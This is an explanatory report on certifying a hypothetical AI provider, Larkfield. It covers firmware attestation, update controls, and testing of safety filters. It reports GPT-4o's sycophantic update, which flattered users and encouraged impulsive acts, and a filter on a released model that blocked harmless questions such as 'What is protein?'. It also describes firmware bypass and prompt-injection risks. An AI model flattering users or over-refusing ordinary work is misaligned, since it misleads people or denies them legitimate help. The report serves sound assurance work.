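Some firmware keeps running beneath the operating system after the machine starts. If someone alters it, security software may not detect the change, because that software, like the filters and logs, gets its information through the altered firmware.

An AI server has firmware in its main processor, accelerators, network cards and storage drives. It also has a management controller, a small separate computer that staff use to run the server remotely. According to NVIDIA, this controller works independently of the operating system and can install firmware and change how the server starts. Ordinary security monitoring often misses it, and a compromise may be impossible to detect. Larkfield's two-person rule for the output filter would not stop someone who controlled this device, since they could start the server with different software.

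### A trusted start, step by step

1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small piece of code that usually sits in read-only memory. Together with the manufacturer's public key, this code forms the root of trust, which everything later relies on and nothing earlier checks.
2. The root of trust checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. This is called secure boot.
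3. It also measures that firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and stores the result in protected memory.
4. Each stage measures the next before handing over control, up to the operating system and, in some designs, the applications.
5. A verifier, which is a program run by Larkfield or an outsider, sends the machine a random number. The machine returns its measurements and the number, signed with a private key held in the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.
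6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with approved values. Larkfield then sends customers' requests only to machines that match.

Every device has its own root of trust in the design from the Open Compute Project, an organisation through which cloud companies and manufacturers share data-centre designs. Another root of trust on the main board collects the devices' reports.

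Secure boot and attestation fail in different ways. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that secure boot stores no secret on the device and only has to prevent anyone from overwriting the public key. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge reports. A root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but the manufacturer can't easily repair it, so engineers try to keep it small.

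If the root of trust works and the key is still secret, a matching report proves that the machine started with approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Approved firmware with a serious bug still produces a matching report, and may keep doing so after an attacker uses the bug to take over the running machine.

Old firmware poses a similar problem, because its signature remains valid after someone discovers a flaw in it. The chip must therefore also refuse to go back to earlier versions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that once servers with its Hopper accelerators have version 1.8.0 of one firmware package, they cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

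A failed match doesn't prove an attack either. Some Hopper accelerators failed attestation after a routine repair that permanently switched off faulty memory channels. NVIDIA explained that the repair had changed the measurements and that older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. An assessor should look at what Larkfield's staff do after such failures. If they are used to putting failing machines back into service, they will do the same when an attack causes the failure.

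### What the Security Level 5 draft asks of hardware

The Security Level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the most detailed rules for AI accelerators. It requires each accelerator to accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even when an attacker fully controls the server around it. Each accelerator must also record its boot measurements for attestation and store its keys where the server can't read them. Accelerators must authenticate one another before they exchange data.

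An attacker might still leak data by running the signed programs that the draft allows on an accelerator, because operations that are each harmless on their own can leak data when run in a certain order. The draft suggests having firmware enforce an approved sequence, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole. It leaves open whether either method is practical for training and running models.

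The supply-chain rules require buyers to write the security features into their contracts while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, because nobody can add them later. Manufacturers must guard against tampering throughout design and production, and suppliers must pass the same requirements on to their subcontractors. The company inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

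The company also tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. It checks that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a sample is a good way to find a design fault, because every chip shares it, but a poor way to find targeted tampering. If someone had altered one chip in every thousand, a random sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance of including an altered one, and the test might still miss the alteration.

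Current products don't meet the draft's requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, but the draft calls for the accelerator to control them itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

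The older American guideline on firmware, NIST SP 800-193, has a simpler structure. A device should protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover a working version. The Security Level 5 draft covers the first two in detail but adds no rule for restoring an accelerator's firmware. Larkfield would need one, since an attacker who damaged the firmware of a thousand accelerators could stop the service without stealing anything.

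### Independent reviews under S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project also runs a programme of outside firmware reviews called S.A.F.E., which Microsoft and Google helped to create. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) reports that cloud companies already hired experts to audit their suppliers' firmware, but that the results usually stayed with the company that had paid for them. Under S.A.F.E., every buyer can use the same review.

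The manufacturer chooses an approved review firm, and the two agree on the scope. The reviewers then examine or write a threat model, which sets out what an attacker might want and be able to do, and read the source code. Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) defines three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

- Scope 1 looks for flaws in the code, such as a secure boot that someone can bypass, passwords written into the program, or debugging tools left in the finished product.
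- Scope 2 examines the boundaries between components, including attestation and encrypted connections.
- Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that it skips a check.

*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes such work at NCC Group, an approved review firm. On one device, unclear boundaries between the main system and a new protected environment made it possible to attack one from the other. On another, the reviewers disturbed the main chip and soon showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass secure boot's firmware checks.

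After the manufacturer has fixed what it can, the reviewers test again and sign a short report that contains a hash of the exact firmware and lists the remaining vulnerabilities with severity scores. Larkfield can compare this hash with the attested measurement from its own machine to check that the machine is running the reviewed firmware. The review also gives some evidence of the firmware's quality. The programme requires a review of every production version, though a follow-up concentrates on what has changed.

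A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result, and manufacturers may publish a report that lists unresolved flaws. But the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page calls a listed device an "approved product", and AMI, a firmware company, announced its review as a "certification". A buyer who sees only the logo could easily think the device had passed. Manufacturers also decide whether to publish, and they may withhold findings while they prepare a fix, typically for up to 90 days. During that time, a report that lists no flaws may be incomplete.

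In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for each type of device. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a review service, accelerators and servers need a root of trust, and all production firmware needs rollback protection and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. This brings the programme closer to certification. But *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) describes the rules as practical guidance rather than definite specifications, and the reviewer explains whether a device that misses one is still secure. An assessor of Larkfield would have to turn the relevant rules into tests with a pass mark.

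The Common Criteria do offer a standard to certify against, sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 1.0* (2022). It lists requirements for protecting firmware and checking updates, but it assumes that the manufacturer's root of trust, development process and supply chain are sound, and it requires only the lowest grade of vulnerability analysis. A certificate based on it would therefore leave unchecked much of what the Security Level 5 draft is meant to check.

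### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Most chip designs are secret, so an outsider can't inspect the root of trust that the whole chain depends on. Caliptra is a root of trust whose circuit design and firmware anyone can read. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a block that manufacturers build into data-centre chips such as processors, accelerators and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project.

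Microsoft says that S.A.F.E. reviewers have examined Caliptra and that outside firms have formally verified it, using mathematical proof to check that the design has stated properties. These checks are better evidence than a manufacturer's assurance about a secret design, but they cover only the Caliptra block. A manufacturer could still connect the block badly to the rest of the chip, and Caliptra would measure firmware correctly even if that firmware were full of flaws.

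| Approach | What it provides | Who checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-193 | Guidelines for protecting, checking and restoring firmware | Nobody in particular; reviewers can use it as a benchmark | Whether a given device follows them |
| Security Level 5 draft | Requirements for accelerators and their supply chain | Mainly the AI company | Recovery, and whether suitable chips will exist in time |
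| S.A.F.E. | Expert review of a particular firmware version | A review firm chosen by the manufacturer | Whether Larkfield's machines run that version |
| Caliptra | An open design for the root of trust | Outside reviewers and anyone who reads the design | Flaws in the rest of the chip and its firmware |

### Which AI accelerators have outsiders reviewed?

The clearest public case is AMD's Instinct MI300X. Bryankel reported in October 2023 that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a published short audit, which covered this product line. SK hynix had published one for a storage drive. AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) announced a review of firmware for management controllers. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators seem to have no published S.A.F.E. report.

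NVIDIA's older H100 has a different kind of certificate, a Level 2 validation (of four levels) under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports the validation and was published by Corsec, NVIDIA's partner in the process. The certificate is useful evidence about how the chip handles encryption and keys, but it is not a review of all the chip's firmware.

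Independent researchers have also examined the H100's generation without the manufacturer's source code. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses public documents and intercepted exchanges between the accelerator's components to reconstruct how it protects data. An outsider can find real weaknesses this way, but a certifier could hardly base a favourable opinion on it, because the parts that remain hidden may contain a serious flaw.

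### Flaws in equipment already in use

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) described flaws in the management controller of the MI300X. An attacker with privileged access could send manipulated commands that deleted files or crashed the controller. A firmware update was available for the affected Supermicro server, but the public dates don't show how long AMD had known about the flaws.

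Another flaw in the MI300X's remote management firmware still has no fix. It lets a privileged attacker read a limited section of memory that should be out of reach. OffSeq's *CVE-2024-21950* reports that AMD reserved the flaw's catalogue number on 3 January 2024, and rates the severity as low. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-21950* (2026) shows that the entry appeared on 15 May 2026, more than 28 months later, with the note "No fix planned". Companies sometimes reserve these numbers in batches, so AMD may have learned of the flaw well after January 2024.

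If Larkfield used the MI300X, it could therefore promise that its accelerators have no known flaw that an attacker of a stated strength can exploit, but not that they have no known flaws at all. The assessor would then check who has privileged access.

Both entries appeared after AMD's prototype audit. The reviewers may have examined other firmware or an earlier version, so the entries don't show that they did poor work. A certificate should name the component, the version and the scope of the review, because "the MI300X has been reviewed" is too vague.

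Management controllers have had security flaws. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2023) credits the company's own attack team with finding 14 flaws in the DGX H100, a server built around its accelerators, and lists the version that fixes the controller. In September 2025 The Hacker News reported two bugs in Supermicro's controllers that let malicious firmware bypass the root of trust. A flaw in the code that checks signatures can lead a machine to accept tampered firmware as genuine, so reviewers need to attack that code directly.

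### What Larkfield could promise

Assessors could test the claim that customers' requests reach only servers on which every device reports a firmware version from a reviewed list. They would use an administrator's account on spare machines to try to install unsigned firmware, an old signed version with a known flaw, and altered firmware for a network card. They would also swap a storage drive for one that isn't in Larkfield's inventory. Each time, the chip should reject the change or Larkfield should take the machine out of service. Finally, the assessors would compare the machines that send reports with those that handle traffic, because checking reports against the list would miss a server that never sends one.

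Some older drives and network cards can't produce a signed report, so Larkfield would have to replace them or list them as exceptions. Larkfield may also struggle to find reviewers for the rest. S.A.F.E. began in 2023 with three review firms, according to ThePrint. More have joined since then, but each must show sample reports and complete a year's probation. Few people know how to read firmware or test chips by disturbing them, and manufacturers with frequent releases all need those people.

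If Larkfield rents its servers, the cloud company controls the management controllers and decides when to update them. Larkfield might obtain a report from the accelerator, but it would normally need the cloud company's help for everything else. Without that help, the certificate could only list the security of the remaining firmware as an assumption. AMD (2025) disclosed a flaw in its graphics and data-centre products, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, through which one customer's virtual machine could read and change the memory of the host and of other customers. On shared hardware, an untested assumption about the lower layers could therefore undermine everything the assessor had tested above them.

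Even a provider that owns its servers depends on the chip maker's signing keys. Someone who stole a key, or a government that forced the chip maker to use one, could produce malicious firmware that every chip would accept. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* proposes treating the S.A.F.E. report as a second signature. The chip would still start the malicious firmware, but the firmware's hash would match no reviewed version, so the verifier would reject the machine. Microsoft adds an unalterable ledger of firmware, which would make it harder for a chip maker to secretly give one customer a special version.

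These safeguards help only if the measurements are accurate. NVIDIA (2026) supplies the reference values for its own network cards, so a verifier that uses only those values relies on NVIDIA. An outside reviewer can replace them with an independent set, but the key that proves a chip's identity also comes from the manufacturing process. If someone copied the key during manufacturing, a counterfeit device could sign a report that passes verification.

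## How can a certificate stay valid when the system is updated?

A certificate can stay valid after an update only if its terms state in advance which changes are allowed and which end the certification. An assessor who examines Larkfield's firmware, filters and approval process in March sees only the version in use then. By the end of April, staff may have rewritten the system prompt six times and retrained a filter twice. Certifiers of IT products and regulators of medical devices already have rules for updates, but they wrote those rules for products that change far less often.

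### What belongs in the assessed configuration

The assessed configuration is the exact set of components and settings that the assessor tested. At Larkfield it needs at least six entries.

| Component | What the assessor records | A change that could void the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, including any compressed copies | Further training makes the model more willing to answer dangerous requests |
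| System prompt | The full text for every product | A new sentence tells the model to follow instructions it finds on web pages |
| Filters | The version of each filter and the score at which it blocks | A higher blocking score lets through answers that the filter stopped in the test |
| Routing | The rules that decide which model and server handle a request | At busy times, requests go to a smaller model that nobody tested |
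| Tools and permissions | Each tool, its allow-list and the actions that need approval | The model gains the ability to send email |
| Serving software | The code that selects each word, the default amount of reasoning and the handling of older messages | A faster method of selecting words sometimes selects the wrong one |

Only the first entry concerns the model itself. A change to any of the others can invalidate a safety finding even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the model answers 20% of dangerous test requests and the output filter misses 10% of those answers, so customers receive dangerous answers to 2% of the requests. If a new system prompt raises the model's answer rate to 60%, customers receive dangerous answers to 6% of the requests, even though the filter hasn't changed.

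The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) instructs auditors to look for a documented baseline that includes weights, compressed variants, test thresholds and runtime settings. The list doesn't name the system prompt, so Larkfield and its assessor should add it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for auditors to verify that the system they tested matches the one in use, including its configuration and context of use.

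### One change through the update pipeline

Larkfield's output filter gives each answer a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.70 or more. An engineer wants to raise this limit to 0.75 because the filter blocks too many answers to harmless chemistry questions.

1. The engineer files a proposal with the new limit, the reason and the expected effect. The assessor wants all proposals from the period, to compare with the changes found on the live servers.
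2. A second person reviews the proposal. The assessor wants to know who reviewed it, what they could see and how often reviewers reject anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines also have auditors test whether people without permission can start a change.
3. Automated safety tests run on the whole configuration with the new limit in place. The assessor wants the test prompts, the results for the old and new versions, proof that staff set the pass mark before the run, and a record of every failed test that someone overruled.
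4. The pipeline signs the exact package that passed, and the live servers refuse anything without a valid signature. The assessor tries to install an unsigned prompt and an unsigned filter setting, and checks who can use the signing key. RAND puts signing and version control among the controls that a company needs from design through to operation.
5. Larkfield releases the change to about 1% of its traffic. The assessor wants to know how Larkfield chose that share and whether it includes every product and type of server.
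6. Staff compare the 1% with the rest. The assessor wants the list of measures, the smallest difference that the comparison could detect, and the results of a trial with a deliberate fault. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends such trials to find out whether monitoring raises the right alarm in time.
7. Someone decides on full release or a rollback to the previous version. The assessor wants the name of the person who decided, the results they relied on and a timed rollback drill.

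Emergency changes need a shorter approval route, but it is also the easiest one to misuse to avoid the others. The Cloud Security Alliance accepts approval after the fact for true emergencies. It has auditors compare the list of exceptions with monitoring alerts, incident logs and customers' reports, which can reveal unrecorded emergency changes. The auditors also check that each exception ended when the emergency did.

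### Updates that went wrong

In the "white genocide" incident, xAI's pipeline failed between review and the live system. Someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an xAI employee.

The live service evidently accepted a prompt that hadn't been reviewed, so a signature check would have caught this change if it required more than one person to sign. Besides the extra checks on employees, xAI promised to publish its prompts and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders review each prompt, but they also need a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

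Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that Grok had also briefly censored sources critical of Musk and President Trump in February 2025, which an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee's unapproved prompt change. In July, two months after xAI promised the reforms, Grok produced toxic content and xAI then removed another directive, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If that directive had gone through the new review, a signature check would have accepted it, and only the safety tests or a more critical reviewer could have stopped it.

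On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, through its normal process. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first run automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests that could block a release, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

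Two days after the release finished, staff could see a problem. They changed the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The automated tests would have caught this update if they had included one for flattery that could block a release. The comparison step took place, but it relied on users' approval, which flattery tends to win. An assessor who checked only that Larkfield compares versions before release would miss this kind of mistake. The assessor also has to check which harms each measure could reveal, and whether an expert's concerns can delay a release when the test results look good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns.

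Anthropic's 2025 failures arose in the software and servers that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
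- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server began to produce occasional errors, such as Thai characters in answers to English questions.
- A rewrite of the code that selects each word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.

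Anthropic tests changes and releases them to small groups first, but its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

The comparison step could have caught the routing error only if staff had divided the results by type of server. Suppose customers normally reject 5% of answers, and a bug doubles that rate in the 0.8% of requests it affects. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.04%, and Larkfield would need more than four million rated answers in each group to detect the difference reliably. Comparing the misrouted requests with ordinary ones would require only a few hundred to a thousand in each group. A simple automated test for unexpected characters could have caught the second bug, and Anthropic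 has since added one. The compiler fault was harder to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Repeatedly comparing the system's results with those from a slower, trusted version of the same calculation would have had the best chance of catching it.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case at Anthropic. Three changes made the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products worse in March and April 2026, but did not affect direct access to the models through its programming interface. A certificate for the interface would have remained accurate, but a customer could easily have assumed that it also covered the coding tool.

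The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which the company accepted until users objected. Since the tests had already detected the loss, only a rule about acceptable losses could have blocked the change.

The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company. Staff might have caught it through a gradual release if they had compared resumed sessions separately. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6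 didn't. The assessor should therefore record which model reviews code at Larkfield, and treat a switch to a weaker one as a change to the pipeline.

The third change added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

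Users' complaints helped OpenAI and Anthropic notice these faults. Larkfield can't rely on complaints if an update weakens its output filter, because a customer who wanted a dangerous answer and got one has no reason to complain. The filter may seem to have improved, since it refuses fewer harmless questions. Larkfield therefore has to send test requests it knows are dangerous through the live service after each update, and keep sending them.

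### Four ways to keep a certificate current

The simplest method is to certify one version and start again when it changes. The certificate then describes exactly the version in use, but if the filter is updated weekly, each certificate is obsolete within days. This method suits firmware better, because firmware changes less often and the certificate can identify the version by its fingerprint.

An expiry date alone doesn't solve the problem. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years, but the CCRA Management Committee's *Certificate Validity* (2021) explains that this is "administrative validity", which covers things such as how long the product stays on the public list. A valid certificate doesn't mean that the product can still resist attacks after four years.

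A second method is to certify the update process, so that every version that passes through the approved pipeline keeps the certificate. This method works when updates are frequent, and it would have exposed xAI's weakness. It provides much less protection against a failure like OpenAI's, where the company tested the update and still made the wrong decision. Such a certificate should therefore not cover how well the filter performs.

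The third method, used by the Common Criteria, sorts changes into classes, only some of which need a new assessment. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer analyses the effect of a change and reports it to the authority that issued the certificate. If the authority agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing. If the effect is major, evaluators examine the changed product, reusing old results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. The Swedish rules, set out in CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), follow the February 2024 edition of the procedure and offer the same two routes.

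Whether a change is minor or major depends more on its effect on the evidence than on its size. A small edit can have wide effects, and CCDB warns that a bug fix may be either minor or major. New hardware beneath a certified product is probably a minor change if it is outside the target of evaluation and the connection between the two stays the same. Changes to the claimed security functions are major.

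These rules fit AI systems poorly, partly because a certificate based on a shallow examination survives more changes. At the lowest assurance level, EAL1, a change to the source code can count as minor because the evaluators never relied on it. If Larkfield's assessor had only tested the filter from outside, Larkfield could rewrite the whole filter and argue that the evidence was unaffected. Any change that can alter an AI component's behaviour should lead to a repeat of the behavioural tests, whether or not the assessor has read the code.

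The developer is also the first to argue whether a change is minor, and the procedure assumes that the authority has an appropriate level of trust in the developer. Larkfield would save time and money each time it called a change minor, so its assessor should define the classes of change and regularly check a sample of the changes that Larkfield did not report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer develops them. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what counts as a pass, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules.

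Such a plan would suit Larkfield's filter. It could allow weekly retraining on new examples, provided that the filter still catches at least 96% of the dangerous answers in a test set that the assessor keeps secret and blocks no more than 1% of harmless ones. Larkfield wouldn't have to wait for permission each week, and it couldn't choose an easier test after seeing the results. But an update could pass and still have a fault that the plan doesn't test for. OpenAI's flattering update, for example, could have passed a similar plan that had no test for flattery.

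The fourth method is to change the certificate's status automatically when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone reviews the change. Software monitors fast-changing settings continuously, a release or serious incident triggers its own review, and slow-changing matters such as governance are audited on a schedule, once or twice a year.

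Automatic lapse protects customers from relying on an outdated certificate, but the rule must define "materially". According to the paper, the field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification. If Larkfield's certificate lapsed after every edit to a prompt, customers would learn to ignore its status. A strict rule could also discourage urgent repairs, as with the certified Cisco routers whose owners had to give up the certified version to fix a critical flaw.

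A certificate can also become outdated when the system hasn't changed. A filter that caught 97% of dangerous answers last year may catch far fewer after someone publishes a new way to disguise them. Common Criteria maintenance considers only changes to the product, so a separate procedure called re-assessment tests an unchanged product against new attacks. If the product passes and its sponsor publishes the report, the certificate's validity is extended. If it fails and the sponsor keeps the report private, the authority moves the certificate to the archive. The certificate holder decides whether to request re-assessment, so Larkfield's certificate should require it at fixed intervals and whenever a serious new attack becomes public.

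The most practical arrangement for Larkfield combines these methods. The assessor certifies the pipeline and a named starting version, agrees in advance on routine changes and their tests, and lets the certificate lapse if Larkfield makes any other important change without a new assessment.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the growing difference between the system the assessor examined and the system now in use. It can happen even if every update passes its tests. Suppose Larkfield's filter caught 97% of dangerous answers when it was certified, and the pipeline accepts any update that lowers that rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, the filter could catch only 92%. Staff could easily overlook each loss, because chance alone typically moves the result by about half a point if each test uses a fresh sample of 1,000 dangerous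 answers. They would notice the five-point loss if they also compared each new version with the certified one.

The Common Criteria rules account for the cumulative effect of small changes. CCDB counts a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major, and maintenance generally ends two years after certification. IPA, which runs Japan's certification scheme, asks developers to check the total change since the original certificate as well as the latest change. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* adds that approved maintenance does not extend the certificate's validity period, so a developer can't use a series of small changes to keep a certificate valid indefinitely.

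Testing each change separately isn't enough, even at the start. OpenAI believes that several changes in its GPT-4o update, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more prone to flattery. Larkfield should test the combination that customers will receive, and repeat the test if another team's change goes live in the meantime.

Drift can also come from unrecorded changes, such as an emergency setting left in place or a group of servers that missed an update. Larkfield can find many of these by comparing the live settings with the approved record every day and using hardware attestation to confirm what the machines are running. That comparison might miss an error like Anthropic's misrouted requests, because each server can match its approved configuration and still receive the wrong traffic. The daily check therefore also needs test requests that enter through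 the same gateway as customers' requests.

### Five changes at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's certificate claims that no change that weakens the output filter takes effect without two people's approval, and that the filter catches at least 95% of the dangerous answers in the assessor's secret test set against an attacker of a stated strength. The certificate also covers the tools the model had during the test. The assessor and Larkfield could then sort five changes as follows.

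| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff replace a broken accelerator with the same model, running the same reviewed firmware | No action | The assessed configuration is unchanged, and the machine's signed report confirms the firmware |
| Staff retrain the output filter on new examples, and it meets the agreed pass marks | Notify | The plan already covers this change, but the assessor needs the results to watch for drift |
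| Staff add a sentence to the system prompt that asks for shorter answers | Notify | The sentence seems harmless, but Anthropic's experience shows that such an instruction can have unexpected effects, so Larkfield sends the full test results |
| Staff raise the filter's blocking limit from 0.70 to 0.75 | Reassess | Answers that score between the two limits now reach customers, and the assessor has to find out how many are dangerous |
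| The model gains a tool that sends email | Reassess | The assessor never tested the permissions for this tool, and a misleading web page could now cause the model to send out a customer's data |

Larkfield records every change, even one classed as "no action". For a "notify" change, it sends the assessor the evidence within a few days and may release the change in the meantime. For a "reassess" change, the assessor repeats the affected tests before the full release, and the results for unaffected parts remain valid. A "notify" change becomes a "reassess" change if the filter's catch rate falls more than one point below the certified version's, even if it remains above 95%.

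The certificate's claims determine what each update requires. If the certificate covered only the two-person rule, raising the blocking limit with two approvals would require no action, because the rule worked. Replacing the approval software would require a reassessment even if the filter stayed the same.

Larkfield also needs an exception for urgent repairs. If someone publishes a working attack on a Saturday night, two authorised people should be able to tighten the filter at once and tell the assessor the next day. The emergency setting should expire after a week unless it has passed through the normal pipeline. An emergency change that loosens a safeguard, for example to end an outage, should suspend the certificate's claim about that safeguard until Larkfield reverses the change.

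## How would filters, allow-lists and block-lists be tested?

An assessor would test a filter by sending it requests that experts have already sorted into dangerous and harmless, then counting how many dangerous ones it lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks. Software applies a list exactly as written, so for lists the assessor would look for bad entries, missing entries and weak rules about who may change the list. Most published results concern filters, and many come from Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models.

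### How a filter scores a conversation

Most of these filters are classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Like Larkfield's output filter, they give each text a danger score and block it if the score reaches a limit the provider chose.

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it bases their training on a "constitution" of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The rules permit explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many sample requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, software translates and rewords them, and the classifier learns from the result. An assessor should read the rules first, because a filter can't be relied on to stop a kind of request that they don't cover.

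In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that evaluates the answer together with the request. It works in two steps to save computing power. A linear probe, which needs very little computation, checks the model's internal calculations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

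The probe complicates certification because it works on the internal calculations of one particular model. A provider that replaces the model must also replace the probe, and the assessor then has to test the filter again.

### Why most alarms are false

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

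Suppose Larkfield receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are right, because harmful requests are rare. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, only about 1% of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, Larkfield would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 105,000 while still catching 95 harmful requests.

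Precision is a poor pass mark because it depends on who uses the service. If harmful requests rose to 1,000 a day, precision would rise to almost 9% without any change to the filter. Overall accuracy is an even worse pass mark, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of requests correctly, compared with 99.9% for Larkfield's.

The assessor should instead set separate limits for the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and consider what Larkfield does after a flag. If it only withholds the answer, one harmless request in a thousand fails, which most customers would probably accept. Closing the account after every flag would lead to more than a hundred wrong closures for every right one, so Larkfield would need a second, more precise check before it closed an account or sent the case to a human reviewer.

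A limit on false positives must also specify whether it applies to requests or sessions. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests will include at least one. An average can also hide a much higher rate for one group. At the same overall rate of 0.1%, if 1% of Larkfield's requests concern biology and they account for 90% of the false positives, the filter wrongly stops 9% of biology requests. The assessor should therefore set a separate limit for people whose ordinary work most resembles what the filter is meant to block.

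The test also has to be large enough. With 400 dangerous requests, a filter that truly catches 95% will usually score between 93% and 97%, so Larkfield and the assessor must agree beforehand how to treat a score of 94%. Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more requests. If a filter raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless requests, the assessor can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 0.1%. But a filter with a true rate of 0.05% would raise at least one false alarm, and so fail that test, more than three times in four. With 50,000 requests, the assessor would expect about 25 false alarms from this filter and 50 from one at the 0.1% limit, which is enough to tell them apart.

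### A filter that stopped too much

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model answers it. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users soon reported many false positives. An immunologist set off the filter with standard cancer terms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" also set it off.

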